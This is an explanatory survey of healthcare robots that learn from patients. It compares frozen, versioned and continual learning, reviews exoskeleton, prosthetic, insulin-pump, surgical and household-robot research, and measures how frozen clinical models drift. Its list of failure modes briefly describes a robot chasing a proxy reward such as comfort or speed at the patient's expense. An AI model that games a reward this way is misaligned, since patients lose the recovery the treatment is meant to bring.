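# Healthcare robots that keep learning from their patients: the safety risks and the proposed controls

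## What does it mean for a healthcare robot to keep learning?

A healthcare robot is a machine that uses sensors, software and motors to help care for people. It may guide a weak arm through an exercise, hold an instrument during surgery or talk with a resident of a care home. Engineers usually train its software on examples beforehand and leave it unchanged once the robot enters service. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots, describes this as the norm, while the robot's surroundings, tasks and joints keep changing.

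A healthcare robot that keeps learning trains on data from each patient, which changes how it treats that patient next time, or how it treats everybody. Researchers have observed very few such robots working with real patients. Most of the evidence about their safety comes from clinical prediction software, simulations and laboratory robots, and it matters which of these a finding is based on.

### An invented robot

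A hypothetical robot, described here with illustrative numbers, helps people recovering from a stroke train their arms in a clinic. The patient straps a forearm into a motorised cuff and reaches for targets on a screen, and the motor helps when the arm lags. The robot holds 20 sessions a day, or 5,000 in a working year of 250 days. After each session, it adjusts how much it helps based on its records of how far and how fast the arm moved, how hard the patient pushed, and how many targets the patient reached.

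### Sensing, deciding, acting

During a session, the robot repeats a short loop. Sensors in the cuff measure position and force. The software works out how far the arm has fallen behind and picks a motor force. The motor applies that force, the arm moves, and the sensors measure again.

The *policy* is the part of the software that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a learned policy as the mechanism that connects perception and decision to movement. In symbols, a = π(x; θ), where a is the action, π is the policy, x is what the robot senses and θ is the policy's *parameters*. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour.

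The simplest policy for the arm robot has one such number. It sets the motor force to F = k × d, where d is how far the arm is behind its path and k is the assistance setting. With k at 2 newtons per centimetre, an arm 3 centimetres behind gets 6 newtons of help, and halving k reduces that to 3. A neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, can do the same job with thousands or millions of parameters, but a therapist can't interpret any single one of them.

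There are two main ways to set the policy's parameters. The first is to learn from demonstrations. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an expert supplies recordings that pair what the robot observed with what it did, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions from similar observations. For the arm robot, the expert would be a therapist guiding real arms. The weakness of this method is that a small error can carry the robot into a situation that the recordings hardly contain. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

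Developers normally train a policy, then keep its parameters fixed while it is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix", because developers retrain only when performance has visibly dropped. They think it is often a mistake, and argue that a system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal in use and the world is too complicated for it ever to have a perfect policy. Their two examples of commercial success are a code-completion tool and a ride-hailing service, where a bad decision does much less harm than a bad push on a patient's stiff shoulder. When a healthcare robot trains during use, the patient is present while it learns. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience.

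Nguyen and colleagues use timescale to separate learning from reacting, which are easily confused. In a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing. For example, when a patient's arm lags and the motor pushes harder, the robot is only following its existing policy. In a slow loop, lasting hours to months, accumulated experience changes the robot. They also require the change to last, which rules out a temporary adjustment that disappears when the patient unstraps.

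### Frozen, versioned, continual

The most important distinction for safety is how the slow loop runs. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction most clearly in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. They are scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but they present their own views, not FDA policy.

A *frozen model*, which regulators call "locked", has parameters that do not change in use. Makers lock a model to prevent it from developing behaviour that nobody has evaluated, but the model may become less accurate as the clinic changes.

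*Versioned updating* means learning in separate steps, each of which produces a numbered version that the maker can test before release. Burgon and colleagues call these "modification steps" and list their typical triggers: a known change in the inputs, a measured fall in performance, a large amount of new training data, or new technology. The model's task, such as reading chest X-rays for disease, stays the same from version to version.

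*Continual learning* means updating a model as new data arrives during use, without a separate release step. The model may change with every case, so evaluators have no obvious point at which to test it, unlike with versioned updating, where they can evaluate each new version.

The terminology is inconsistent across the primary documents. Burgon and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for versioned models, while the FDA's glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use "adaptive" for both versioned models and continual learning. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA also uses "unlocked" for continual learning, and notes that it had not yet authorised any unlocked AI device.

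How fast a system changes does not determine whether it is learning continually or being updated in versions. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, splits adaptation into two stages: the algorithm learns how to change, and then an update puts the changed version into use. A robot could therefore learn all day in the background but release an update only once a month. Versioned updates can also be very fast. Behdin and colleagues describe the code-completion tool Cursor Tab as going from one release to the next in one and a half to two hours. They count this as continual learning, but by the definitions above it is closer to versioned updating. A safety reviewer would want to know whether anybody can test a version properly in two hours.

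### Four questions to ask of any learning robot

Two robots can both update in versions and carry very different risks, so the label needs filling in.

When a healthcare robot keeps learning, the part that changes may be a controller setting, a stored profile of the patient ("tires after twelve minutes") or the weights of a neural network. An engineer can test a single setting across its whole range in an afternoon, but nobody can do that with a million weights. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues also includes the robot's perception, its memory, the way it breaks a task into steps and its model of its own body among the parts that can change. They report a trend towards putting changes in small modules, where developers can reverse them, and leaving the main weights alone.

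Learning robots also differ in whose data drive the change. The FDA's 2019 paper mentions adaptation to a local patient population and even to one physician's preferences. A robot can also learn from the data of a whole fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that improve a shared policy from their pooled experience, and *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains one policy across many tasks, using a reward of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Neither project is in healthcare. Pooling gives a robot far more to learn from than one patient could, but it also means that a bad lesson from one clinic can reach patients at every clinic that shares the policy.

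*How often does it change?* Lee, Choi and colleagues argue that the frequency and scope of change together shape the risk and determine whether oversight is feasible. If the arm robot changes after each of its 20 daily sessions, a therapist who reviews every change would do 100 reviews in a five-day week.

Another question is *who approves the change*: a clinician, the maker, an automated test or nobody. People can take part in the learning without approving its results. In the 96-robot project, human operators label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, which is different from deciding whether a new policy should run. According to Behdin and colleagues, the ride-hailing company Lyft ran extensive experiments before the worldwide launch of a matching system that learns from live results. Lyft had checked the learning method, but it could not have checked in advance every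 state the system would later reach by learning.

The same arm robot can come out quite differently on the four questions, depending on how its maker builds it:

| | Personal setting | Clinic network | Fleet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | One number, k | Network weights | Network weights |
| Whose data? | One patient | Every patient at one clinic | Patients at every clinic that has the robot |
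| How often? | After each session | Once a month | Every night |
| Who approves? | Nobody, within limits the maker has set | The maker, after a test | An automated test |
| Kind of learning | Continual | Versioned | Versioned, provided a failed test blocks the release |

The personal setting is continual learning. It is probably the least dangerous of the three entries in the table, because only one number changes, within known limits, and it affects only one person.

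### A hard case: the robot that remembers

Robots that hold conversations are hard to classify under the definitions. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory built for Kim, a humanoid robot head that speaks using a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). The software turns each piece of conversation into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning and stores the list in a database. When somebody speaks to Kim, the software looks up the stored items closest in meaning and adds the best matches to the language model's instructions, without changing the model's weights.

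In the study, a memory changed what the robot said. Given the same prompt, the robot Kim suggested ordering pizza without the memory and ramen with it, because the person had named ramen as a comfort meal. But the 43 participants watched edited videos online, and the researchers had loaded the memories by hand from a questionnaire. No participant lived with a robot that gathered memories over months.

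The FDA glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, since its "parameters or configuration cannot be updated". Kim's parameters fit this definition, but Kim as a whole does not, because its answer to the same question depends on what it has stored. Its answers may shift even without a new memory, because the look-up favours items that are recent or that it has retrieved often.

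"Frozen" properly describes a component of a robot, so an arm robot with a frozen network and a growing file on each patient still learns. Retrieved memory is part of the language model's input, so the model stays locked when the memory changes, but the patient deals with the whole robot. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, distinguishes "model" from "device" for much the same reason, since a device may contain several models along with other functions. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which is about software agents, explains that if the parameters cannot change, all adaptation has to come through the input, and the policy changes because the memory does.

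A robot can also fail the same-output test before it has learned anything, if its language model picks words partly at random. According to the FDA's 2024 paper, products built on generative AI can by design give different outputs for the same input. Asking Kim one question twice therefore proves little. A better check would be to ask the question many times, wipe Kim's memory, and ask it many times again.

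### How learning can go wrong

- Patients, equipment or treatment habits change over time, and a model that suited last year's clinic becomes less accurate in this year's (drift).
- Training on new patients can overwrite what the robot learned from earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that Lee and Lee (2020), in *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice*, name as a main obstacle to continual learning in medicine.
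- The robot's own actions shape the records from which it next learns, so an early error can confirm itself (a feedback loop).
- A robot that learns to maximise something easy to measure, such as comfort, may stop making the patient do the work that brings recovery (a proxy reward).
- Learning by trial and error usually means making a mistake several times before learning not to repeat it, as *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) acknowledges, and here the mistakes happen to patients.
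- An update can invalidate safety checks that engineers made on the previous version, even when the robot has become better at its task, a problem that *Physical AI* (2026) sets out.
- Each of a series of updates can pass a test for being "no worse" than the one before, while the small losses add up (bio-creep).
- Without version control, which the IMDRF draft lists among the risks, staff may be unable to tell which version of the robot treated which patient.

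## Which healthcare robots learn from patients, and how?

The healthcare devices that learn from their users mostly learn a few numbers, such as when an ankle motor should push and how hard. Some robots retrain large neural networks on their own experience, but they fold laundry and pack phones rather than provide care. Other robots fall between these two and learn a child's level at a game, the names of household objects, or the steps of an operation on a pig's gallbladder. Few of the people who tested any of these robots and devices were patients.

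### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to make movement easier. An ankle exoskeleton pushes once per step, and four numbers describe the push: how strong it gets, when it peaks, how quickly it builds up and how quickly it fades. The best values differ between people, so researchers let software search for each wearer's best values while they walk, a method called human-in-the-loop optimisation.

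In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, people aged 65 and over walked on a treadmill that matched their pace while researchers measured their energy use from their breathing. Every two minutes, the software tried a new set of the four numbers, scored it on the walker's speed and energy use, and used the scores to pick the next set. Participants spent four hours on training and optimisation, enough time for at most 120 sets, then walked with and without the device's help in a final session to compare the two.

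Four hours of laboratory measurements is demanding for somebody who struggles to walk. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) replaced these measurements with wearable sensors on a portable ankle exoskeleton. Their method found equally good settings four times faster. After an hour of ordinary walking in a public place, the tuned device raised people's chosen speed by about 9% and cut the energy they used per distance by about 17%, compared with normal shoes.

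Another approach lets the wearer search for the best settings. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 healthy people adjusted four parameters of a hip exoskeleton until the help felt right. Each person took about 11 minutes and tried about 30 settings. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the same device with its motors giving no help. This comparison overstates the benefit because it leaves out the effort of carrying the device. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride, which is a good reason to tune the device separately for each person.

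Samples this small are normal in the field. *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* tested four users, and not all of them tried every combination of joints. *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms* reports that many exoskeletons that do well in the laboratory have brought limited benefit outside it.

In these experiments, the learning stops when the tuning session ends, while researchers are still watching, and the wearer then walks with fixed settings. Stroke rehabilitation controllers that adjust how much they help can keep changing throughout a course of treatment.

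### Prosthetic knees and insulin pumps

Prosthetists already personalise artificial knees by hand. On a microprocessor knee such as Ottobock's C-Leg, which controls how strongly the joint resists bending, they adjust settings with names they understand, such as "Swing Flexion Angle". A powered leg has many more settings because it also has to drive the joint, and to do so differently for each activity. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* says the technical burden this places on clinics is one reason powered legs are uncommon. Tuning them by hand is slow and may be inaccurate, according to *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, so several research groups have tried to automate it.

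In 2019, Yue Wen, Jennie Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust 12 settings of a powered knee. The software learned from the gap between the knee's actual movement and a target movement. It reached the target after about 300 strides, or ten minutes of walking, and did better when it started from what it had learned in an earlier session with the same person. But only two people took part, one of whom had an amputation, and both walked at a fixed speed on a treadmill. The experiment showed that the method can work, but provided little evidence of how well it would work on stairs or with a tired user.

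This kind of tuning is most advanced in automated insulin pumps, which are not robots. They adjust insulin doses using regular readings from a glucose sensor, and some also adapt to their user over days. Insulet's Omnipod 5 revises its estimate of the user's daily insulin need each time the user fits a new pump, about every three days. Beta Bionics' iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and adapts its dosing based on the glucose readings that follow its doses.

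The evidence for the iLet is much stronger than for any robot in this survey. In a 13-week randomised trial, 219 people with type 1 diabetes used the device and 107 continued their usual care. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Severe low blood sugar was somewhat more frequent in the device group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

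A pump like this adjusts its dose settings for each user, using the same rule for everyone. The maker can test that rule on many simulated and real users before sale, and set fixed limits on the dose. This probably explains how the FDA could clear the iLet in 2023 and still write in 2024 that it had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device. The arm robot's assistance setting k could be tested and limited in the same way, but a network with a million weights is too complicated to test as thoroughly.

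### Robots that adapt to a child, a conversation or a plate of food

Socially assistive robots help by talking, playing or encouraging, usually without touching anyone. In 2019, Caitlyn Clabaugh and colleagues reported on a robot that spent a month in the home of each of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. It used reinforcement learning to choose how hard the next exercise should be and how much feedback to give, based on how the child had done so far. Every child improved at the skills the exercises targeted. Because all of them had the adaptive robot, the study can't separate the effect of the adaptation from that of a month's practice.

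This is one of the few cases covered here in which a robot spent weeks in people's homes learning from the people it was meant to help. It could change only a narrow range of things. A poor choice made the game dull or frustrating, and the software could use the next answers to correct it.

Robots for older adults increasingly use large language models, which help them converse flexibly but do not make them learn from their patients. *A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that the models are mostly used for conversation. Robots that give physical help are rarer, and they usually choose from a short list of permitted actions. Most of the evidence is about whether people like the robot and can use it, and few studies measured health.

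A robot's improvement is easy to mistake for learning. In one example, engineers upgraded a humanoid robot in the waiting area of a geriatric hospital between two rounds of testing and added a language model. This versioned update, rather than any learning by the robot itself, raised its acceptability score from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 and its usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100.

Feeding robots come closer to learning from their mistakes. Spearing a piece of banana takes a different movement from spearing a carrot, and no maker can test every food. In 2020 Ethan Gordon and colleagues at the University of Washington gave a feeding robot a small set of fork movements. The software picked a movement based on the food's appearance, recorded whether the piece stayed on the fork, and updated its estimate of how well that movement works on similar-looking food. Engineers call this a contextual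 bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the result of each choice is known immediately.

The robot quickly found the best movement for new foods, even though it started from a model trained on quite different ones. But its failed attempts happened on the plate, where a failure damages only the food. The result doesn't carry over to moving a fork into the mouth of somebody who can't turn away, because a failed attempt there could injure them.

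### What happens when ordinary people do the teaching

All of these devices learn from measurements. A home robot would also have to learn from what people choose to tell it, and people do not teach in an orderly way. *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*, by Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, reports the largest test of such teaching described here, with 60 participants and 300 sessions. The participants were all students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, aged 18 to 37, so the study provides evidence about how people teach robots but not about patient care.

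Each student had five sessions with a one-armed robot called Fetch, about six days apart on average. In each session they placed five household objects in front of it, typed a name for each one, and saved as many pictures as they liked. Then they asked the robot to find objects from that day or from earlier sessions, and it pointed to the one it picked. An experimenter stood by with a remote emergency stop.

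The researchers divided the students among three learning methods. One trained the robot only on the current day's objects. Another retrained it on every picture saved so far. The third represented each object by a few typical examples and compared new pictures with those. The table shows the average share of requests in which the robot found the right object.

| Learning method | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
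|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's objects only | 52% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| All pictures so far | 59% | 61% | 48% | 46% | 51% |
| Typical examples | 53% | 54% | 54% | 53% | 55% |

The fall from 52% to 26% is catastrophic forgetting, which the researchers expected because they included that method as a baseline. The other two rows are more worrying for home use, because the robot was wrong about half the time even when it stored every picture.

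How the students taught the robot explains some of this. Between them, the students gave each of the 25 objects between 5 and 18 different names, and sixteen students used one name for at least two objects. Only 11 of the 60 retaught an object from an earlier session, although the robot often got those objects wrong. Developers probably can't rely on most users to correct a robot's old mistakes. Experience with programming robots made no significant difference to the robot's accuracy.

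The same experiment also measured how the students taking part felt about the robot. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that their trust in the robot and their view of its competence fell over the sessions when it forgot objects, and that they did not find it very trustworthy with any of the methods. In the interviews, Ayub and colleagues counted 92 remarks that the robot was inaccurate or unreliable and 31 that it could help older adults.

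### A surgical robot trained on staged mistakes

The systems described so far learn only some settings or the names of objects, but training shaped nearly everything SRT-H does. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to carry out the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes two small tubes with clips and cuts them. It ran on a da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot that a surgeon normally steers by hand.

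SRT-H has an upper and a lower policy. Every three seconds, the upper policy uses recent images from the camera inside the operating area to produce a short instruction in words, such as "place the second clip". It also flags whether something has gone wrong and, if so, produces a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower policy turns the correction, or the instruction if no error is flagged, into about two seconds of movement.

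*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 recordings on 34 pig gallbladders, totalling about 20 hours. Two research assistants without clinical qualifications, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot through 17 small tasks. To get many recordings from each organ, they used clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close.

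Human corrections entered the training in two ways. First, the assistants deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example beside the tissue they should have grasped, and recorded the recovery. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the team kept these recordings separate and trained on them with the correction flag switched on, so that the software learned when to recover as well as how. Second, the team gave the upper policy an extra round of training, which it calls "HL Dagger". In the general DAgger method, people watch a policy at work and supply the right answer for the situations it gets into, and developers add those answers to the training data.

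The finished system completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not seen before without a human correcting it, though people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper policy chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time, and that the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. Since the robot finished every procedure, it must have recovered from many wrong corrections.

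Eight successes out of eight do not rule out a high failure rate. A system that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. When collecting the data, the team left out about 10% of tissues because they had unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, which a surgeon would have to deal with in a patient.

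A spoken correction can redirect SRT-H's arm at once without changing any of the robot's weights. Any learning happens later, when developers train on the recording. The Robot Report's statement that SRT-H "learns from this feedback" is therefore easy to misread. Nobody corrected the robot during the eight test procedures, so there was no such feedback to learn from. SRT-H has not learned from patients either, because it has never been used on one.

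### Robots that learn from their own practice

The most capable learning robots work outside healthcare. They run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence has built RECAP, a method for improving these models with practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of RECAP on laundry, cardboard boxes and an espresso machine.

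In RECAP, a robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A human operator may also take over to correct a mistake. The developers then train a second network to predict, at any moment of an attempt, how many steps remain until success. They can use these predictions to grade single actions. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, the robot acts for 10 steps, and the network now predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in 10, so its actions were 10 steps better than predicted. Engineers call this difference the *advantage*.

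Finally, the developers retrain the robot's policy on all the attempts, good and bad, labeling each action's advantage as positive or negative. They always label human corrections positive because they assume the expert was right. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions include the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

In a test with a single T-shirt, the robot often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, its success rate reached 97%. On the harder tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human help. After the first round, a larger share of the robot's attempts succeeded, but it completed fewer boxes per hour than before. A clinic that installed that version would have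 needed to know about both changes.

RECAP uses versioned updating, in which the developers collect a batch of data, retrain the model and release the new version. Amin and colleagues say they chose batches for convenience. They start each round from the original model instead of the latest version because they found that this helps stop the robot from drifting over several rounds.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a newer method that is closer to continual learning. The large model stays frozen while a much smaller network learns to edit its movements. The small network trains on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates per second, and a penalty discourages large departures from the large model's proposed movements. The robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of practice, or two hours including resets. Half of its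 attempts were then faster than any human demonstration in the training data. Speed is useful for plugging in cables, but most people would worry about a robot that moved a patient's arm faster than any therapist had, and its developers would have to make sure that the reward did not favour speed.

Other groups pool the practice of many robots. In *Learning While Deploying*, 16 two-armed robots shared a policy that reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, typically after a few hours of practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 96 robots. When one failed, the software took up to three seconds of what that robot had seen shortly before the attempt ended and looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained more heavily on what those robots had done. Success at packaging phones rose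 from 79.2% to 98.3% on robots that had not contributed to the training data. During learning, robots could be running different versions of the policy, which would make version control harder in a clinic.

None of these projects involved a person who could be hurt, and in all of them it was clear within minutes whether an attempt had worked, such as whether a phone was in its box. It may take months to find out whether a patient's arm has recovered, so a healthcare version of RECAP would need another signal to learn from in the meantime.

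In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets other developers upload their own data, retrain the company's models and run them on their own robots. A care robot maker would no longer need to build such a model itself.

### What is in routine use

*Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that surgeons used da Vinci robots in 2.68 million procedures in 2024. The surgeons directed every movement themselves. Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy under the usual classification, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Microprocessor knees with settings chosen by a prosthetist and insulin pumps that adapt within fixed rules are also in ordinary use. The self-tuning exoskeletons and knees, the adaptive tutor for autistic children, the feeding robot and SRT-H are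 research systems.

It is harder to say whether any robot with a regulator's clearance updates its own weights while treating patients. The FDA said in 2024 that it had authorised no unlocked AI device, but robotics has changed a great deal since. Nandi, writing in December 2026 about a journal article on healthcare robots, reports that robots with substantial independent clinical roles have not reached routine use. A robot that retrains itself is therefore unlikely to be in routine use in such a role, but Nandi's report doesn't rule out simpler machines, such as a delivery cart that learns its way around a ward.

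A maker of hospital robots could similarly collect recordings from its fleet across many hospitals, train a new version at its own offices and send it out as an ordinary software update. The fleet would then be learning from patients, or at least from the corridors they use, even though no robot changed by itself. The published fleet results come from phone packaging and grocery shelves, so they don't show whether makers of hospital robots already do this. A hospital that wants to know should ask the maker what data leave the building and whether they are used for training.

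## Why not freeze the robot once it has been tested?

The simplest way to prevent a robot from learning something harmful is to stop it from learning once it has passed its tests. Freezing is a sensible default for any part of a robot that could injure somebody. But the patients, the clinic and the robot's hardware keep changing after the software is frozen.

### The case for freezing

Suppose engineers spend a month testing one version of the arm robot. If its parameters stay fixed, the results will still apply in the five-thousandth patient session, but if the robot adjusts its network after every session, they will apply only to the version the first patient uses.

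Faults are also easier to trace in a frozen robot. If it pushes too hard, engineers can feed the recorded sensor readings into the same version and reproduce the push, unless the policy has a random element. They can then look for the cause and check that a repair works. If ten clinics use the same version, their complaints all concern the same software, so a rare fault shows up sooner than if each clinic's robot had learned its own policy.

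Freezing also rules out bad updates. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that any modification to a clinical model could make it worse.

A less obvious benefit of freezing the robot is that people can learn to use a machine that stays the same. *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration* (Lee, Cubillos and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who had lost a hand and who moved virtual fingers through electrodes implanted in the arm. The software stayed fixed for 283 days, and performance did not decline significantly even though the muscle signals changed from day to day. The user had adapted to the software, which might have been harder if the software had been adapting too. This result comes from only one person.

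### Three kinds of drift

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of drift. In its notation, X is the model's input, Y is the outcome the model predicts, and P is how often each occurs.

- **Drift in the inputs** changes P(X) but not the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, a clinic fits the arm robot with a new camera, and the images are brighter than any in the training data.
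- **Drift in how common a condition is** changes P(Y), while patients with the condition look the same as before. The clinic might begin to admit people sooner after their strokes, so that more of them have painful shoulders.
- **Drift in the link between signs and outcomes** changes P(Y|X), the chance of an outcome given the same inputs. Suppose a new therapy protocol tells patients to pause at each target. A motionless arm used to mean that the patient needed help, and now it means that the patient is following instructions. The frozen robot pushes anyway.

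Some changes are of more than one kind. For example, moving a camera changes the images, and it also changes which real position of the arm corresponds to a given spot in the image.

A frozen model's estimates can become wrong just because a condition becomes more or less common among its patients. Suppose 10% of patients have a painful shoulder, and a certain hesitation is nine times as common in those patients as in the rest. The odds that a hesitating patient has a painful shoulder are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. If the share with painful shoulders rises to 20%, the odds become 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, or about a 69% chance, but the frozen model still estimates 50%.

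### How much frozen clinical models decay

The best measurements come from hospital prediction software. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during that time.

The study measured AUROC and calibration. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about a fifth of the patients rated at 20% have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low.

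| What the system predicts | AUROC before launch | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, usually failed before the ranking of patients by risk did. In the first six months, the intensive care model's AUROC, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell to 0.88 (the ideal is 1). Later, on the usual reading of its calibration figures, a patient it rated at 50% had a real risk of about 41%. A robot that stops when the estimated risk of injury passes a fixed limit needs an accurate estimate, and good ranking alone would not protect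 the patient.

The decline was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. This association across four systems doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that a hospital could disrupt a frozen model by changing when nurses enter their notes.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that replayed 409,307 real visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model predicted how many children would need a bed each day. Without retraining, its average error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was 1.79 beds. The frozen model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, so the decline would have looked much less alarming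 by that measure alone.

Some models decay less than this. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a Hong Kong model trained on 2008 patients had an AUROC of 0.85 on 2018 patients, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the 2008 model's calibration may have been worse.

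*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports that a model's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.586 when the share of fully drug-resistant cases halved. A change in prevalence does not by itself alter AUROC, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the mix of bacteria. The later test also had only 60 cases.

Developers can train a model so that its performance declines more slowly. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents a method whose model lost 2.64% of its performance in two years, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on a single year's data. A rival method declined least over eight years but started with the lowest worst-case performance, so a buyer should ask about both the rate of decline and the starting worst-case performance.

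### How much frozen robots decay

Far less is known about robots, and none of the measurements below comes from a robot treating patients. Simulations show that learned policies can be very sensitive to camera movement. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), one policy succeeded in 93.3% of attempts when only the background changed but in 56.4% when the camera moved. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports that even a quarter of its standard camera shift cut another policy's success rate from 68.2% to 36.0%. These experiments impose a sudden change, so a clinic can't use them to predict how much worse its robot will be after a year.

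*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, a 2026 survey, lists causes of slower decay: sensor noise varies with temperature, motors weaken as batteries run down, and vibration and wear upset calibration. Short tests often miss these effects. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports a rare observation from a real machine, a dancing humanoid that ended a 9.7-minute routine about 1.5 metres from where it started. It had strayed less three months earlier with the same policy. The team suspects that the calibration of the robot's joints and motion sensor is the cause but has not confirmed this.

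Devices that read signals from the body can lose accuracy within hours. Donnelly, Seminati and Metcalfe (2025), in *Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses*, used muscle-signal recordings from ten healthy people to test software that recognises hand grasps. Without retraining, accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points between the first session and the second, later the same day. By the tenth session, on the fifth day, the loss was 42 points. The two best retraining methods cut that loss to about 6 points.

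Brain implants have a similar problem. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions in which a person with an implant moved a computer cursor. When they applied old software to sessions one or two weeks later, a false pull on the cursor was typically about 79% as strong as the user's full effort, enough to make control almost impossible. If such a device were frozen completely, the patient might not be able to use it a month later.

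### What has to stay fixed

The behaviour of a robot like Kim can still change after its weights are frozen, because its answers also depend on its stored memories. Changes to the maker's written instructions to the language model, or to the documents a robot consults, can also alter its behaviour.

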